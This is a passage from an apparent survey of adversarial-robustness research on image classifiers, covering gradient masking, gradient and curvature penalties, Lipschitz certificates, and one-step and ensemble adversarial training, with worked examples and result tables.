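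Mahmood and colleagues fixed this with a version of Croce and Hein's logit-based loss. The original loss has a denominator that requires a third logit, which a two-class problem doesn't have, so they kept only the numerator, which is the wrong class's logit minus the right class's. This is essentially Carlini and Wagner's loss from 2016. The table shows ResNet-20's accuracy with each loss under the same attack, AutoAttack's step-adjusting version of PGD.

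| Training set and attack loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cases, cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear cases, logit difference | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |
| With borderline marks, cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| With borderline marks, logit difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The cross-entropy rows show two of the warning signs. Accuracy rises as the attacker's budget grows, and it stays far above zero even at 255/255.

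At 8/255, though, the repaired loss changes accuracy much for only one of the six models, ResNet-20 trained with borderline marks. ResNet-20 trained on the clear cases resists both versions of the attack, even though its gradients had vanished on all 1,000 ovals. Masked gradients had made the cross-entropy figures untrustworthy, but most of them were about right at small budgets. Mahmood and colleagues believed they were the first to find gradient masking in undefended classifiers, but Guo and colleagues had reported it in ordinary networks four years earlier, so the novelty lies more in the detailed numerical diagnosis.

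For a ballot scanner, even a high robust accuracy may be too low. In one example, a candidate leads by 41.5% to 39.5% and 12% of voters leave the contest blank. If a dishonest printer adds a faint pattern that makes the scanner read one blank oval in ten as a vote for the trailing candidate, that candidate wins by half a point. Some of the leader's votes are also lost because the scanner sees two marks. In physical tests, printing and scanning destroyed much of the pattern. At a perturbation size of 16/255, judged invisible on paper, ResNet-20 still read 96.2% of the altered blank ovals correctly, while CaiT read 13.6% correctly and the support vector machine none.

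## Penalising large weights and steep input gradients

A penalty on the logits adds little robustness because a network can shrink its logits without moving its decision boundaries. A penalty on the weights has the same weakness, which we can work out exactly for a linear classifier.

### The linear case

A linear classifier for two classes multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results, together with a constant b:

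$$s(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_n x_n + b$$

It answers class A if the score s is positive and class B if it is negative. Take an image of class A with a positive score, and an attacker who may move each pixel by at most ε. The attacker's best plan is to lower every pixel that has a positive weight and raise every pixel that has a negative one, each by the full ε. Pixel i then takes ε|wᵢ| off the score, so the lowest score within the budget is

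$$\min_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} s(x+\delta) = s(x) - \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = s(x) - \varepsilon \|w\|_1$$

The 1-norm, ‖w‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of w. The formula ignores the rule that pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, but it is otherwise exact because a linear score has the same slope everywhere. For the same reason, FGSM is the best possible attack on a linear score.

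For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, the score drops by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.0314, or about 0.96. Each input contributes only about 0.0003. An image with an initial score of 1.2 is still classified correctly, but one with a score of 0.9 falls below zero and is misclassified.

Halving every weight and the constant limits the attacker to taking 0.48 off the score, but it also halves the score of the first image, from 1.2 to 0.6. Whether an image is safe depends on the ratio s(x)/‖w‖₁, which is the smallest budget that reaches the boundary. For this image the ratio is 1.2/30.72 before the change and 0.6/15.36 after it, or about 10/255 both times.

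Weight decay, the usual penalty, adds a multiple of the sum of the squared weights to the training loss. In a linear model, shrinking all the weights also shrinks the scores of correctly classified images, which raises the rest of the loss. Training therefore has to find weights that reach a good score with a small sum of squares, and this pushes the boundary away from the images in Euclidean distance. If an attack is limited by how much it can change each pixel, resisting it requires a small sum of absolute values instead, which can be quite different.

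Suppose one pixel (after centring and rescaling) is +1 in class A and −1 in class B, and a hundred others are +0.1 in class A and −0.1 in class B. A classifier can reach a score of 1 on class A by giving the strong pixel a weight of 1 and ignoring the rest. Its squared weights and its absolute weights both sum to 1. Weight decay penalises the sum of squares, so it favours giving the strong pixel a weight of 0.5 and each weak one 0.05. This produces the same score, but lowers the sum of squares to 0.5 and raises the sum of absolute values to 5.5. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.03 on this scale can then lower the score by 0.165, which is 5.5 times the 0.03 possible against the first classifier.

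In deep networks, shrinking the weights can reduce the logits even more without changing any decision. For example, halving every weight in a ten-layer network divides the logits by 1,024 if the network has no bias terms and uses the standard ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, gives a version of this for a network's last layer. The relative change in a class score depends only on angles and the relative size of the disturbance, because the length of the weight vector cancels.

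### Weight decay in experiments

Some early work was nevertheless optimistic about weight decay. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, argued that it appears superior to adversarial training because it stays stable over a broader range of conditions, whereas adversarial training protects against the perturbations used in training and tends to make other weaknesses worse. They also combined the two in one small model that resisted several white-box attacks. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) reports that weight decay mattered more than people had suspected in a small network on MNIST, but that it seemed to help less as models became more non-linear. We would expect this if the linear argument above explains the benefit.

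Weight penalties did much worse in a more recent comparison on CIFAR-10, reported in *MPD-SGR* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). The comparison used spiking networks, whose units pass on all-or-nothing pulses over several time steps. A weight-regularised network trained without adversarial examples classified 92.49% of unaltered images correctly, but 25.18% under FGSM and 0.88% under PGD.

Weight decay improves adversarial training. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) varied its strength from zero to 5 × 10⁻³ on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. The best value was 5 × 10⁻⁴, which many others already used, and turning weight decay off lowered robust accuracy by 5.06 percentage points. This improves a defence that already works, and it is about the only well-supported gain from weight decay.

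### Penalising the slope itself

In a deep network the slope differs from image to image, so the weights are a poor handle on it. It makes more sense to penalise the slope at each training image. Using the same first-order approximation as FGSM, the worst loss within the budget is

$$\max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \varepsilon \|\nabla_x L(x)\|_1$$

If the approximation were good, training on the right-hand side would do the work of adversarial training without running any attack.

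Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested a close relative of this idea, which penalises the squared Euclidean length of the gradient:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{(x,y)} \left( L(\theta,x,y) + \lambda \|\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\|_2^2 \right)$$

Drucker and LeCun introduced this penalty in 1992 as double backpropagation, to improve accuracy on new images. Penalising the gradient's Euclidean length suits an attacker with a limit on Euclidean distance. Seck, Loosli and Canu (2019), in *L 1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense*, instead penalised the 1-norm of each output's gradient, which suits a limit on the change to each pixel.

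The name describes how training computes the penalty:

1. Run the network forward on an image and compute the loss.
2. Work backwards through the layers to the pixels. This gives the input gradient, and the software keeps a record of how it got there.
3. Add the penalty to the loss and work backwards again, through both earlier calculations, to find how each weight affects the total.

The last step needs second derivatives, since it asks how a weight changes a slope. *Towards Robust Training of Neural Networks by Regularizing Adversarial Gradients* (2018) puts the price at one extra backward pass (a later section compares the costs). There is also a way round the second derivatives. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, replace them with a finite difference, which needs only two ordinary backward passes. If d is the direction of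 the gradient with its length set to 1, and h is a small distance, then

$$\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_2 \approx \frac{L(x+hd) - L(x)}{h}$$

They found that the error in this approximation helps robustness. This is plausible because the right-hand side uses the loss at a distance h from the image, where an adversarial input might lie, and the exact gradient doesn't.

Ross and Doshi-Velez tested small networks on MNIST, SVHN and notMNIST (letters in many typefaces). The gradient penalty worked well against FGSM examples computed on other models. At budgets above 0.3 it generally did better than adversarial training, though that training used only one-step FGSM examples. They chose the penalty's strength by its accuracy against transferred examples, which favours the penalty in that comparison. They concede that the networks "seem vulnerable to white-box attacks". For the iterated attacks, they asked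 11 people to judge the images instead of measuring accuracy, because the altered digits had often come to look like the target digit. That is reasonable when an attack has no tight limit on the change, but it doesn't show how accurate the networks are at a fixed small budget.

A one-step attack can make a gradient penalty look much more effective than it is. Jiang and colleagues' own method for spiking networks scored 47.59% on CIFAR-10 under FGSM but 20.55% under PGD. Even the PGD score may be too high, because of how gradients are computed in these networks. A spiking unit fires when its internal voltage crosses a threshold. This step has no useful slope, so both training and attacks replace it with a smooth function whose slope is non-zero only near the threshold. The penalty reduces the share of voltages in that range. Some of the gain in robustness should be real, because a small change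 to the image can flip only units that are close to firing. But the penalty also removes the gradient that the attack follows, so an attacker might do better with a wider smooth function, in the manner of BPDA.

### Loss gradients and Jacobians

Training can also lower a penalty on the gradient of the loss without moving the decision boundary, by making the logits larger. Larger logits push the probabilities towards 0 and 1, which shrinks this gradient, as in defensive distillation.

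A Jacobian penalty closes this loophole by using the logits instead of the probabilities. The Jacobian contains the slope of every logit with respect to every pixel value, 10 × 3,072 entries for CIFAR-10, and the penalty is usually the sum of their squares. However, training can now lower that sum by shrinking all the logits, as it can with logit squeezing. Robustness depends on the gap between the logits relative to how fast it closes as the input changes, and neither penalty targets this ratio.

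A method can also shape the Jacobian instead of shrinking it. Robust networks tend to have input gradients that look like the image, so in 2020 Chan and colleagues trained a network to have an image-like Jacobian and reported 15.5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Croce and Hein found only 0.26% when they tested it with AutoAttack, so image-like gradients can evidently occur without robustness.

### Flat at the image, steep a little further out

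A penalty on input gradients controls the slope only at the training images, even if the network cannot evade the penalty through scaling. Seck and colleagues repeat an objection from earlier work that such a penalty constrains the network only very near those images.

Some arithmetic shows how badly the estimate can fail. Measure distance in steps of 1/255 along the attacker's chosen direction, and suppose the loss after t steps is

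$$L(t) = 0.1 + 0.01\,t + 0.025\,t^2$$

The slope at the image is 0.01 per step. In a two-class problem, the answer flips when the loss passes ln 2, about 0.69, because the probability of the right class then falls below one half. If the loss kept rising at 0.01 per step, the attacker would need 59 steps. With the squared term included, the loss passes 0.69 in fewer than five steps and reaches 1.78 at eight.

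In this example the gradient is small but still points the right way, so PGD succeeds and a tester would discover the vulnerability. If the loss surface is jagged as well as curved, PGD can get stuck and the tester may miss the vulnerability. A defence against both problems has to control the loss throughout the region of allowed perturbations.

### Penalising curvature

To find such a defence, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, first studied how adversarial training changes the loss surface. They measured the curvature of an ordinary ResNet-18's loss around 100 test images, using the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels). After they trained the network for some further rounds on adversarial examples, the curvature was sharply lower.

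When the loss is closer to linear, single-step attacks become nearly as effective as multi-step ones. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, the original CIFAR-10 network had 38.0% accuracy under FGSM and 0.2% under 20 steps of PGD. After the adversarial fine-tuning, it had 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD.

They then proved how curvature limits robustness if the loss is exactly quadratic near the image. Let c be the amount by which the loss has to rise before the answer flips, and ν the largest curvature in any direction. The shortest successful change r, in Euclidean length, satisfies

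$$\|r\| \ge \frac{\|\nabla L\|}{\nu} \left( \sqrt{1 + \frac{2\nu c}{\|\nabla L\|^2}} - 1 \right)$$

In the example above, the gradient is 0.01, the curvature is 0.05 and c is 0.59. The formula gives 4.7 steps, which is the true answer because the bound is exact in one dimension. As the curvature goes to zero, the bound approaches c/‖∇L‖, the linear estimate of 59 steps. Smaller gradients also increase the bound, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warn that imposing them may give a false sense of robustness.

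Their penalty, CURE, compares the gradient at the image with the gradient a short distance h away:

$$\|\nabla_x L(x+hz) - \nabla_x L(x)\|^2$$

The direction z is the sign pattern of the gradient, scaled to length 1. Checking all 3,072 directions would be far too slow, and earlier work had found that the loss curves most along the gradient. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its logits have no curvature except where the pieces join. The distance h must be large enough for the comparison to cross some of these joins.

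CURE needs two backward passes per update and only 20 epochs of fine-tuning on a normally trained network. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a wide ResNet trained with CURE reached 41.4% accuracy under 20-step PGD, against 45.8% for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. For ResNet-18, the figures were 36.3% and 43.7%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran sensible checks for gradient masking. Up to 100 steps of PGD lowered the wide network's accuracy only to 41.1%, and a gradient-free attack was weaker than PGD, leaving 44.5%, as expected if gradients are not masked.

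Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack on both CURE networks and measured robust accuracies of 38.50% and 33.70%. The wide network's accuracy fell 2.9 points from its original figure, compared with 1.8 for Mądry and colleagues' network under the same attacks. The original CURE figures were therefore somewhat too high, but most of the robustness was real, even though CURE never trains the network to classify adversarial examples correctly. CURE still falls five or six points short of adversarial training.

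### Penalising departures from a straight line

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, dropped the quadratic model and measured directly how far the loss departs from a straight line anywhere within the budget:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon, x) = \max_{\delta} \left| L(x+\delta) - L(x) - \delta^\top \nabla_x L(x) \right|$$

The change in the loss is the linear part plus whatever the linear part misses, and γ is the most that it can miss. So for every allowed change δ,

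$$|L(x+\delta) - L(x)| \le |\delta^\top \nabla_x L(x)| + \gamma(\varepsilon, x)$$

Both terms on the right have to be small for the network to be safe, but plain gradient penalties address only the first. Qin and colleagues penalise both. For each image, they run a short gradient search for the change δ at which the loss differs most from its linear approximation. They then penalise this difference and the linear term |δᵀ∇L| at that δ.

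A small γ is nearly enough by itself, because the cross-entropy loss is never negative. If the loss starts near zero and is almost linear, it can't rise steeply in one direction, because it would then fall just as steeply in the opposite direction and go below zero. In symbols, L(x−δ) ≥ 0 implies δᵀ∇L ≤ L(x) + γ, so the loss anywhere within the budget is at most 2L(x) + 2γ. With a loss of 0.1 at the image and γ = 0.2, that is 0.6, below the 0.69 at which a two-class answer flips. This isn't a certificate, because γ is itself a maximum that a search can underestimate. Qin and colleagues prove a different bound to the same effect, but found that keeping the linear term still helped in practice, especially on ImageNet.

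The penalty also counters gradient masking. If the loss is nearly linear, PGD can't get stuck, and a weak attack finds almost all the adversarial inputs that a strong one does. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy at 8/255 for networks of the same architecture, all trained by Qin and colleagues. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that explicitly balances accuracy on unaltered images against robustness.

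| Training method | Weak attack | Strong attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 56.76% | 53.96% | 48.79% |
| TRADES | 51.63% | 50.46% | 49.48% |
| Curvature penalty (CURE) | 48.56% | 47.28% | 45.43% |
| Local linearity penalty | 54.24% | 52.99% | 51.13% |

Adversarial training ranks first under the weak attack but third under the strongest, which tries every wrong class. Someone who tested with only the weak attack would therefore have chosen the wrong method. Qin and colleagues suggest that even standard adversarial training may involve some gradient masking, and its eight-point drop between the two attacks makes that plausible.

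A larger network trained with the local linearity penalty had a reported accuracy of 52.81% under attack, and AutoAttack gave 52.84%. It was the only one of the 49 models in Croce and Hein's survey whose accuracy did not fall below the reported figure. The figure held up because Qin and colleagues had already attacked the model with a version of PGD that ran 200 steps from each of 180 starting points. It is almost nine points above the 44.04% of Mądry and colleagues' network, but only about three of those points come from the penalty. Adversarial training with the same larger architecture and smooth activation reached 49.79% under Qin and colleagues' strongest attack.

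On ImageNet at 4/255 the gain was larger. The penalty gave 47.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training, and its search took two steps per image instead of thirty. Qin and colleagues used 1,000 test images, which is enough to detect a seven-point gap, but they left out their strongest attack because trying all 1,000 classes would have taken days. At 16/255 both methods had about 6% accuracy under attack, and the penalty had lower accuracy on unaltered images, at 51.2% compared with 64.1% for adversarial training.

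Like adversarial training, this method searches for δ, but a poor search does it less harm. With two search steps, adversarial training produced a jagged loss surface and 0% accuracy under the strongest attack, whereas training with γ as the only penalty gave 44.50%. For that reason, *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) adds nearly the same penalty to one-step adversarial training, whose failures the next section covers.

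### Smooth activations and the return of the plain gradient penalty

By 2019 the plain gradient penalty had produced no competitive result on ImageNet. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, found that the activation function caused much of the problem. They trained a Swin Transformer, a modern vision network with smooth activations, and penalised the 1-norm of the loss gradient at unaltered images only, without searching for adversarial inputs during training. On ImageNet, the network had 51.58% accuracy under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 4/255. Adversarial training with three PGD steps, starting from the same kind of pre-trained network, gave 56.12%. Accuracy on unaltered images was about the same, at 77.78% and 77.20% respectively.

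To isolate the cause, they took a ResNet-50, replaced its ReLU activations by one of two smooth alternatives (GeLU and SiLU), and trained every version in the same way. These are the ImageNet results, with AutoAttack at 4/255:

| Training and activation | Unaltered images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty, ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% |
| Gradient penalty, GeLU | 60.34% | 30.00% |
| Gradient penalty, SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% |
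| Adversarial training, ReLU | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| Adversarial training, GeLU | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| Adversarial training, SiLU | 60.58% | 33.40% |

The activation function makes a difference of 23 points or more for the gradient penalty and one or two for adversarial training. A ReLU unit has slope 0 or 1. A small change to a weight usually leaves that slope unchanged, but if it switches the unit on or off, the slope jumps. Double backpropagation cannot account for these jumps, so its weight updates may not lower the penalty. (Qin and colleagues also used a smooth activation, because their argument assumes a smooth loss.) Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also needed a very low initial learning rate and an optimiser that adapts its step sizes. Without these, training collapsed even in smooth networks, which may explain some of the earlier failures.

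A penalty at the data points alone shouldn't work this well, given the flat spots described above, so masking is the obvious suspicion. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested for it thoroughly. Accuracy fell in the order expected without masking: 63.59% against examples transferred from the adversarially trained network, 54% against direct PGD and 51.58% against AutoAttack. Doubling the length of AutoAttack's gradient attacks broke only another 0.02% of images, and adding two more attacks broke 0.08%. Accuracy fell smoothly to zero as the budget grew. The method's designers ran these tests themselves, and AutoAttack isn't tailored to the method, but only an unusual kind of masking would pass every test.

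Curvature measurements help explain the result. In the ordinarily trained Swin Transformer, the largest second derivative averaged about a million. The gradient penalty reduced it to 0.79, close to the 0.75 from adversarial training, even though the penalty has no curvature term. It seems a smooth network can't easily be flat at over a million training images and steep just beside them. The old objection still explains the remaining gap. The two robust networks have similar slopes at the images themselves, but along the path of an attack, slope and curvature grow faster in the network trained with the gradient penalty.

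The method is less impressive on CIFAR-10. Under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 8/255, a small ResNet trained this way had 39.60% accuracy, compared with 42.05% for an adversarially trained model. That model was itself weak, with only 69.81% accuracy on unaltered images.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also revisited the idea of image-like gradients. They trained a network so that the gradient of a class logit lined up with the edges in the picture, with no penalty on the gradient's size, and it kept 35.02% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack. When they aligned the absolute value of the gradient instead, the network learned a shortcut in which the gradient flipped sign from pixel to pixel, and it wasn't robust.

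### Lipschitz limits and what they prove

All of these penalties act at or around the training images, and the evidence that they work comes from attacks that failed. A limit on the network's slope everywhere would give a proof. A network f, which turns an image into a list of logits, is K-Lipschitz if

$$\|f(x) - f(x')\|_2 \le K \|x - x'\|_2 \quad \text{for all } x, x'$$

In words, moving the image by some Euclidean distance moves the logits by at most K times that distance.

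The certificate takes two lines. Let m be the gap between the true class's logit and its strongest rival's. The most efficient way to close a gap between two logits is to lower one and raise the other equally. If each moves by t, the gap closes by 2t and the list of logits moves a distance of √2 t, so the gap can't close by more than √2 times the distance moved. A change δ to the image therefore closes it by at most √2 K‖δ‖₂, and the answer cannot change as long as

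$$\|\delta\|_2 < \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,K}$$

The same holds for rival classes with lower logits, since their gaps are larger. As in the linear case, only the ratio m/K matters. Doubling all the logits doubles both m and K, so the guarantee doesn't change.

K is hard to find. For a single layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, K is the matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen any vector. ReLU never increases distances, so the product of the layers' spectral norms is a valid K for the whole network, but often a very loose one. Suppose the first layer doubles one coordinate and halves another, and the second layer does the reverse. Together they change nothing, so the true K is 1, but the product of the norms is 4. Over ten layers with a norm of 2 each, the product is 1,024, and a logit gap of 10 certifies a distance of only 0.007.

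Designers therefore build the limit into the layers. Parseval networks, which Cissé, Bojanowski and colleagues introduced in 2017, use a training step that keeps the rows of each weight matrix close to perpendicular and of length 1, so that the spectral norm stays near 1. Because the norm is only approximately 1, a proof still requires computing the norms after training. 1-Lipschitz networks make the limit exact, for example by using a formula for each matrix that can only produce rotations and reflections. Such matrices preserve length in every direction, which removes the overestimate that arises in the product of the norms when layers stretch inputs in different directions.

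ReLU is a problem for 1-Lipschitz networks because it can shrink the distance between inputs, and later layers aren't allowed to stretch it back. For example, ReLU turns the pair (3, −1) into (3, 0), which loses the information in the second number. Many 1-Lipschitz designs instead sort the numbers in pairs, turning (3, −1) into (−1, 3). Sorting is non-linear but preserves the length.

Training then has to produce large gaps between logits without any help from larger weights. The share of test images that the network classifies correctly and certifies at a given distance is a lower bound on its robust accuracy at that distance, so gradient masking can't inflate it. (Certificates can also come from averaging over noise, which needs no limit on the layers and has its own section.)

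These certificates are measured in Euclidean distance, and they are much smaller when converted to a per-pixel limit. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it a Euclidean distance of 1.74. A 1-Lipschitz network needs a logit gap of about 2.5 to certify that distance. A gap of 0.5 certifies a distance of 0.35, which is equivalent to changing every value by only 1.6/255.

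## One-step adversarial training and the ensemble that partly repaired it

Adversarial training with PGD computes several extra gradients for every training image. FGSM needs only one, so early defences for ImageNet classifiers used one-step examples for training instead. The attack follows the gradient of the same network that training is changing, so training can lower the loss on FGSM examples either by making the network robust or merely by making FGSM bad at finding adversarial examples.

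### Two solutions to one training problem

One-step training takes the min-max problem of adversarial training and replaces the inner maximum with the loss at the FGSM example:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ L(\theta, x_{\text{FGSM}}, y) \right]$$

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, pointed out that a flexible enough network can bring this close to zero in two very different ways. Either no allowed change raises the loss much, which is what the trainer wants, or the loss is low at the FGSM example and high elsewhere within the budget:

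$$L(\theta, x_{\text{FGSM}}, y) \ll \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

They called the unwanted solution a degenerate minimum.

A one-dimensional example shows how a small change in the loss can hide an adversarial example from FGSM. Suppose the loss at an image is 0.1. It rises by 0.1 for every step of 1/255 in one direction and stays at 0.1 in the other. With a budget of eight steps, FGSM reaches a loss of 0.9, past the 0.69 at which a two-class answer flips. Training could fix this by flattening the whole slope. But it could also put a dent in the loss, half a step wide, so that the slope exactly at the image points the wrong way. FGSM then takes its eight steps in the flat direction and finds a loss of 0.1. The training loss is as low as if the whole slope had been flattened, but the adversarial example in the other direction is still there.

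### What happened to Inception v3

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio trained Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, on a variant of FGSM that steps towards the class the network considers least likely, with a budget of up to 16/256. The trained network resisted one-step attacks but not many-step ones. They concluded that it should still be safe from attackers who could not see its weights, because many-step attacks transferred poorly between networks.

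Tramèr and colleagues tested that network again, along with an Inception ResNet v2 they had trained the same way. The table gives error rates, so higher numbers are worse for the defender.

| Attack at 16/256 | Inception v3, ordinary | Inception v3, one-step training | Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | Inception ResNet v2, one-step training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% | 19.6% | 19.8% |
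| One step on its own gradient | 69.6% | 26.6% | 50.7% | 21.4% |
| One step, transferred from Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% | 56.3% | 37.5% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% | 69.9% | 41.6% |

The adversarially trained Inception v3 appeared almost immune to attacks computed from its own gradient, which raised its error only 4.6 points above its error on unaltered images. But examples computed on an undefended network, without access to the trained model's weights, raised its error to 36.3%. For the two ordinary networks, the direct attack was stronger than the transferred one, as expected.

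Adversarial training weakened the one-step attack itself, so the examples it produced were less effective against other networks too. One-step examples from the trained Inception v3 gave Inception v4 an error of 31.1%, compared with 39.2% for those from the ordinary version. If the trained network had only learned to recognise the pattern that this attack produces, its examples should have kept fooling other networks as often as before.

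The gradients were also longer in the trained network, averaging 0.17 against 0.10 in the ordinary one. The loss was therefore steeper at the images, but in a direction unhelpful for an attack. The similarity between the one-step and many-step perturbations (the cosine of the angle between them, where 1 means the same direction) fell from 0.13 to 0.02. For each of 500 correctly classified images, Tramèr and colleagues also looked for sets of mutually perpendicular adversarial perturbations that lined up with the gradient. At the larger budgets, about 80% of the images had none, but most of the others had 90 or more out of a maximum of 100, which suggests that the network had not become robust.

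### A random first step

The attack in the fourth row of the table spends part of its budget, α, on a random step before it computes the gradient:

$$x' = x + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}(r), \qquad x_{\text{adv}} = x' + (\varepsilon - \alpha)\, \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_{x'} L(\theta, x', y))$$

Here r is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution, and α is half the budget. The version in the table aims at the least likely class, as the attack used in training did.

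On a linear loss, this method raises the loss by only half as much as FGSM on average, because the random half of the budget has no average effect. The random step can help only if the gradient at the image is a worse guide than the gradient a short distance away. In the dent example, a random step of four lands outside the dent. If it lands on the uphill side, the slope there is correct, and the remaining four are enough to reach the old adversarial example.

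For the adversarially trained Inception v3, the random step raised the error from 26.6% to 64.8%. Two gradient steps reached only 58.3%, so a random direction worked better than the network's own gradient for the first half of the attack. The random step also raised the error of the ordinary networks, but by 6 to 10 points rather than 38. This smaller rise suggests that the loss is slightly rough near the images even without a defence.

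On MNIST, training on the random-start attack produced a network with over 90% accuracy against that attack but 18.0% against 20 steps of PGD.

### Training on other networks' adversarial examples

Ensemble adversarial training computes some of its adversarial examples on networks other than the one being trained. The trainer first collects a few ordinary networks and freezes them. For each batch, the trainer randomly picks either the network under training or one of the frozen ones, computes one-step adversarial examples on it, and substitutes them for half of the batch. Changes to the new network's loss during training do not weaken the examples computed on the frozen networks. The ensemble is used only during training, and the result is a single classifier.

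Tramèr and colleagues then attacked the trained models with adversarial examples made on three networks that had played no part in training. They used five kinds of attack on each network and on all three together, and recorded the highest error from the twenty combinations.

| Network and training | Unaltered images | One step on its own gradient | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, one-step | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
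| Inception v3, ensemble with two frozen networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with three frozen networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, one-step | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble with two frozen networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

The gain against transfer attacks is clear, at 6.8 to 7.5 points, with little loss of accuracy on unaltered images. A third frozen network added almost nothing, so the benefit comes mainly from using examples that training cannot weaken and much less from their variety. The gradients also improved, and a two-step attack once again beat the random-start attack, as expected when gradients are not masked.

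But an attacker who knows the weights can still fool the ensemble-trained networks. Under white-box random-start and many-step attacks, they had about the same error as the one-step Inception v3. Tramèr and colleagues left out the exact figures "for brevity", but the table for the one-step network suggests errors of around 60% after only two gradient steps. They acknowledged this weakness and claimed robustness only to transfer attacks. Their theoretical guarantee for transfer attacks covers future attacks only if these are not much stronger, on average, than the ones in training. They also noted that if the classifier returns probabilities, an attacker can get around the defence by estimating the gradient from queries and then running the random-start attack.

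In the opening round of a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and defences, the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 came first of 70 entries, with an average accuracy of 95.3% against the runner-up's 89.9%. The organisers had deliberately picked easy images, on which the network scored 97.9% without any attack, and the entrants' attacks could not use its weights. The winning team then published the network, which let later attacks target it directly.

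In the final round, the winning defence, a denoiser, averaged 95.3% accuracy but fell to 11.8% under some attacks. The highest worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, came from an entry that randomly altered each image before passing it to the published ensemble-trained network. The entry with the second-highest average accuracy used the same network after random resizing and padding, a preprocessing step that Athalye and colleagues later defeated by averaging gradients. The network therefore did help against a varied field of attackers, but the 53.6% includes any contribution from the random alterations and applies only to the attacks submitted.

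### Catastrophic overfitting

Three years later, one-step training came back as a way to save computation. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trained on FGSM examples that started from a random point anywhere within the budget, and reported that this worked as well as PGD training. Unlike the earlier random-start attack, theirs can first shift each pixel by any amount up to the full budget, instead of exactly half of it. It then takes a longer gradient step and projects the result back into the budget. On MNIST, over ten runs at a budget of 0.3, training on the older attack gave 34.58% accuracy under PGD, with a standard deviation of 36 points. Training on the new one gave 86.21%, with a standard deviation of less than one point.

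On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 and 50 steps of PGD from ten starting points, the details of the step mattered enormously.

| Training attack | Unaltered images | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the image itself | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| Random start, step of 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random start, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
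| Random start, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD with seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The zeros come from a failure that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. The network becomes fairly robust over many passes through the training data (epochs). Then, within an epoch or two, its accuracy under PGD falls to zero, even on the training images. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded one such collapse around epoch 23. PGD accuracy fell from 40.1% to 0.0% while FGSM accuracy rose from 43.5% to 86.7%, so someone tracking only FGSM accuracy would have thought that robustness had doubled.

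This collapse is a sudden move into the same degenerate minimum. Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced it even in a network with a single layer of four filters. During the collapse, one filter turned into an edge detector that strongly amplifies pixel noise, and the gradients at an image and at a nearby random point became almost unrelated. When the researchers set that filter to zero, the gradients largely agreed again.

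The successful runs have real robustness. For small MNIST networks, Wong and colleagues used exact methods to check whether any adversarial example existed within a budget of 0.1. They proved 96.8% of test images safe for the one-step network and 96.7% for the PGD-trained one, and gradient masking cannot inflate those figures. On CIFAR-10, where such proofs were infeasible, their claim to match PGD training was too strong. In their own table, one-step training is 4.6 points behind PGD training when both use the same fast training schedule.

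### Why the random start helps, and where it stops helping

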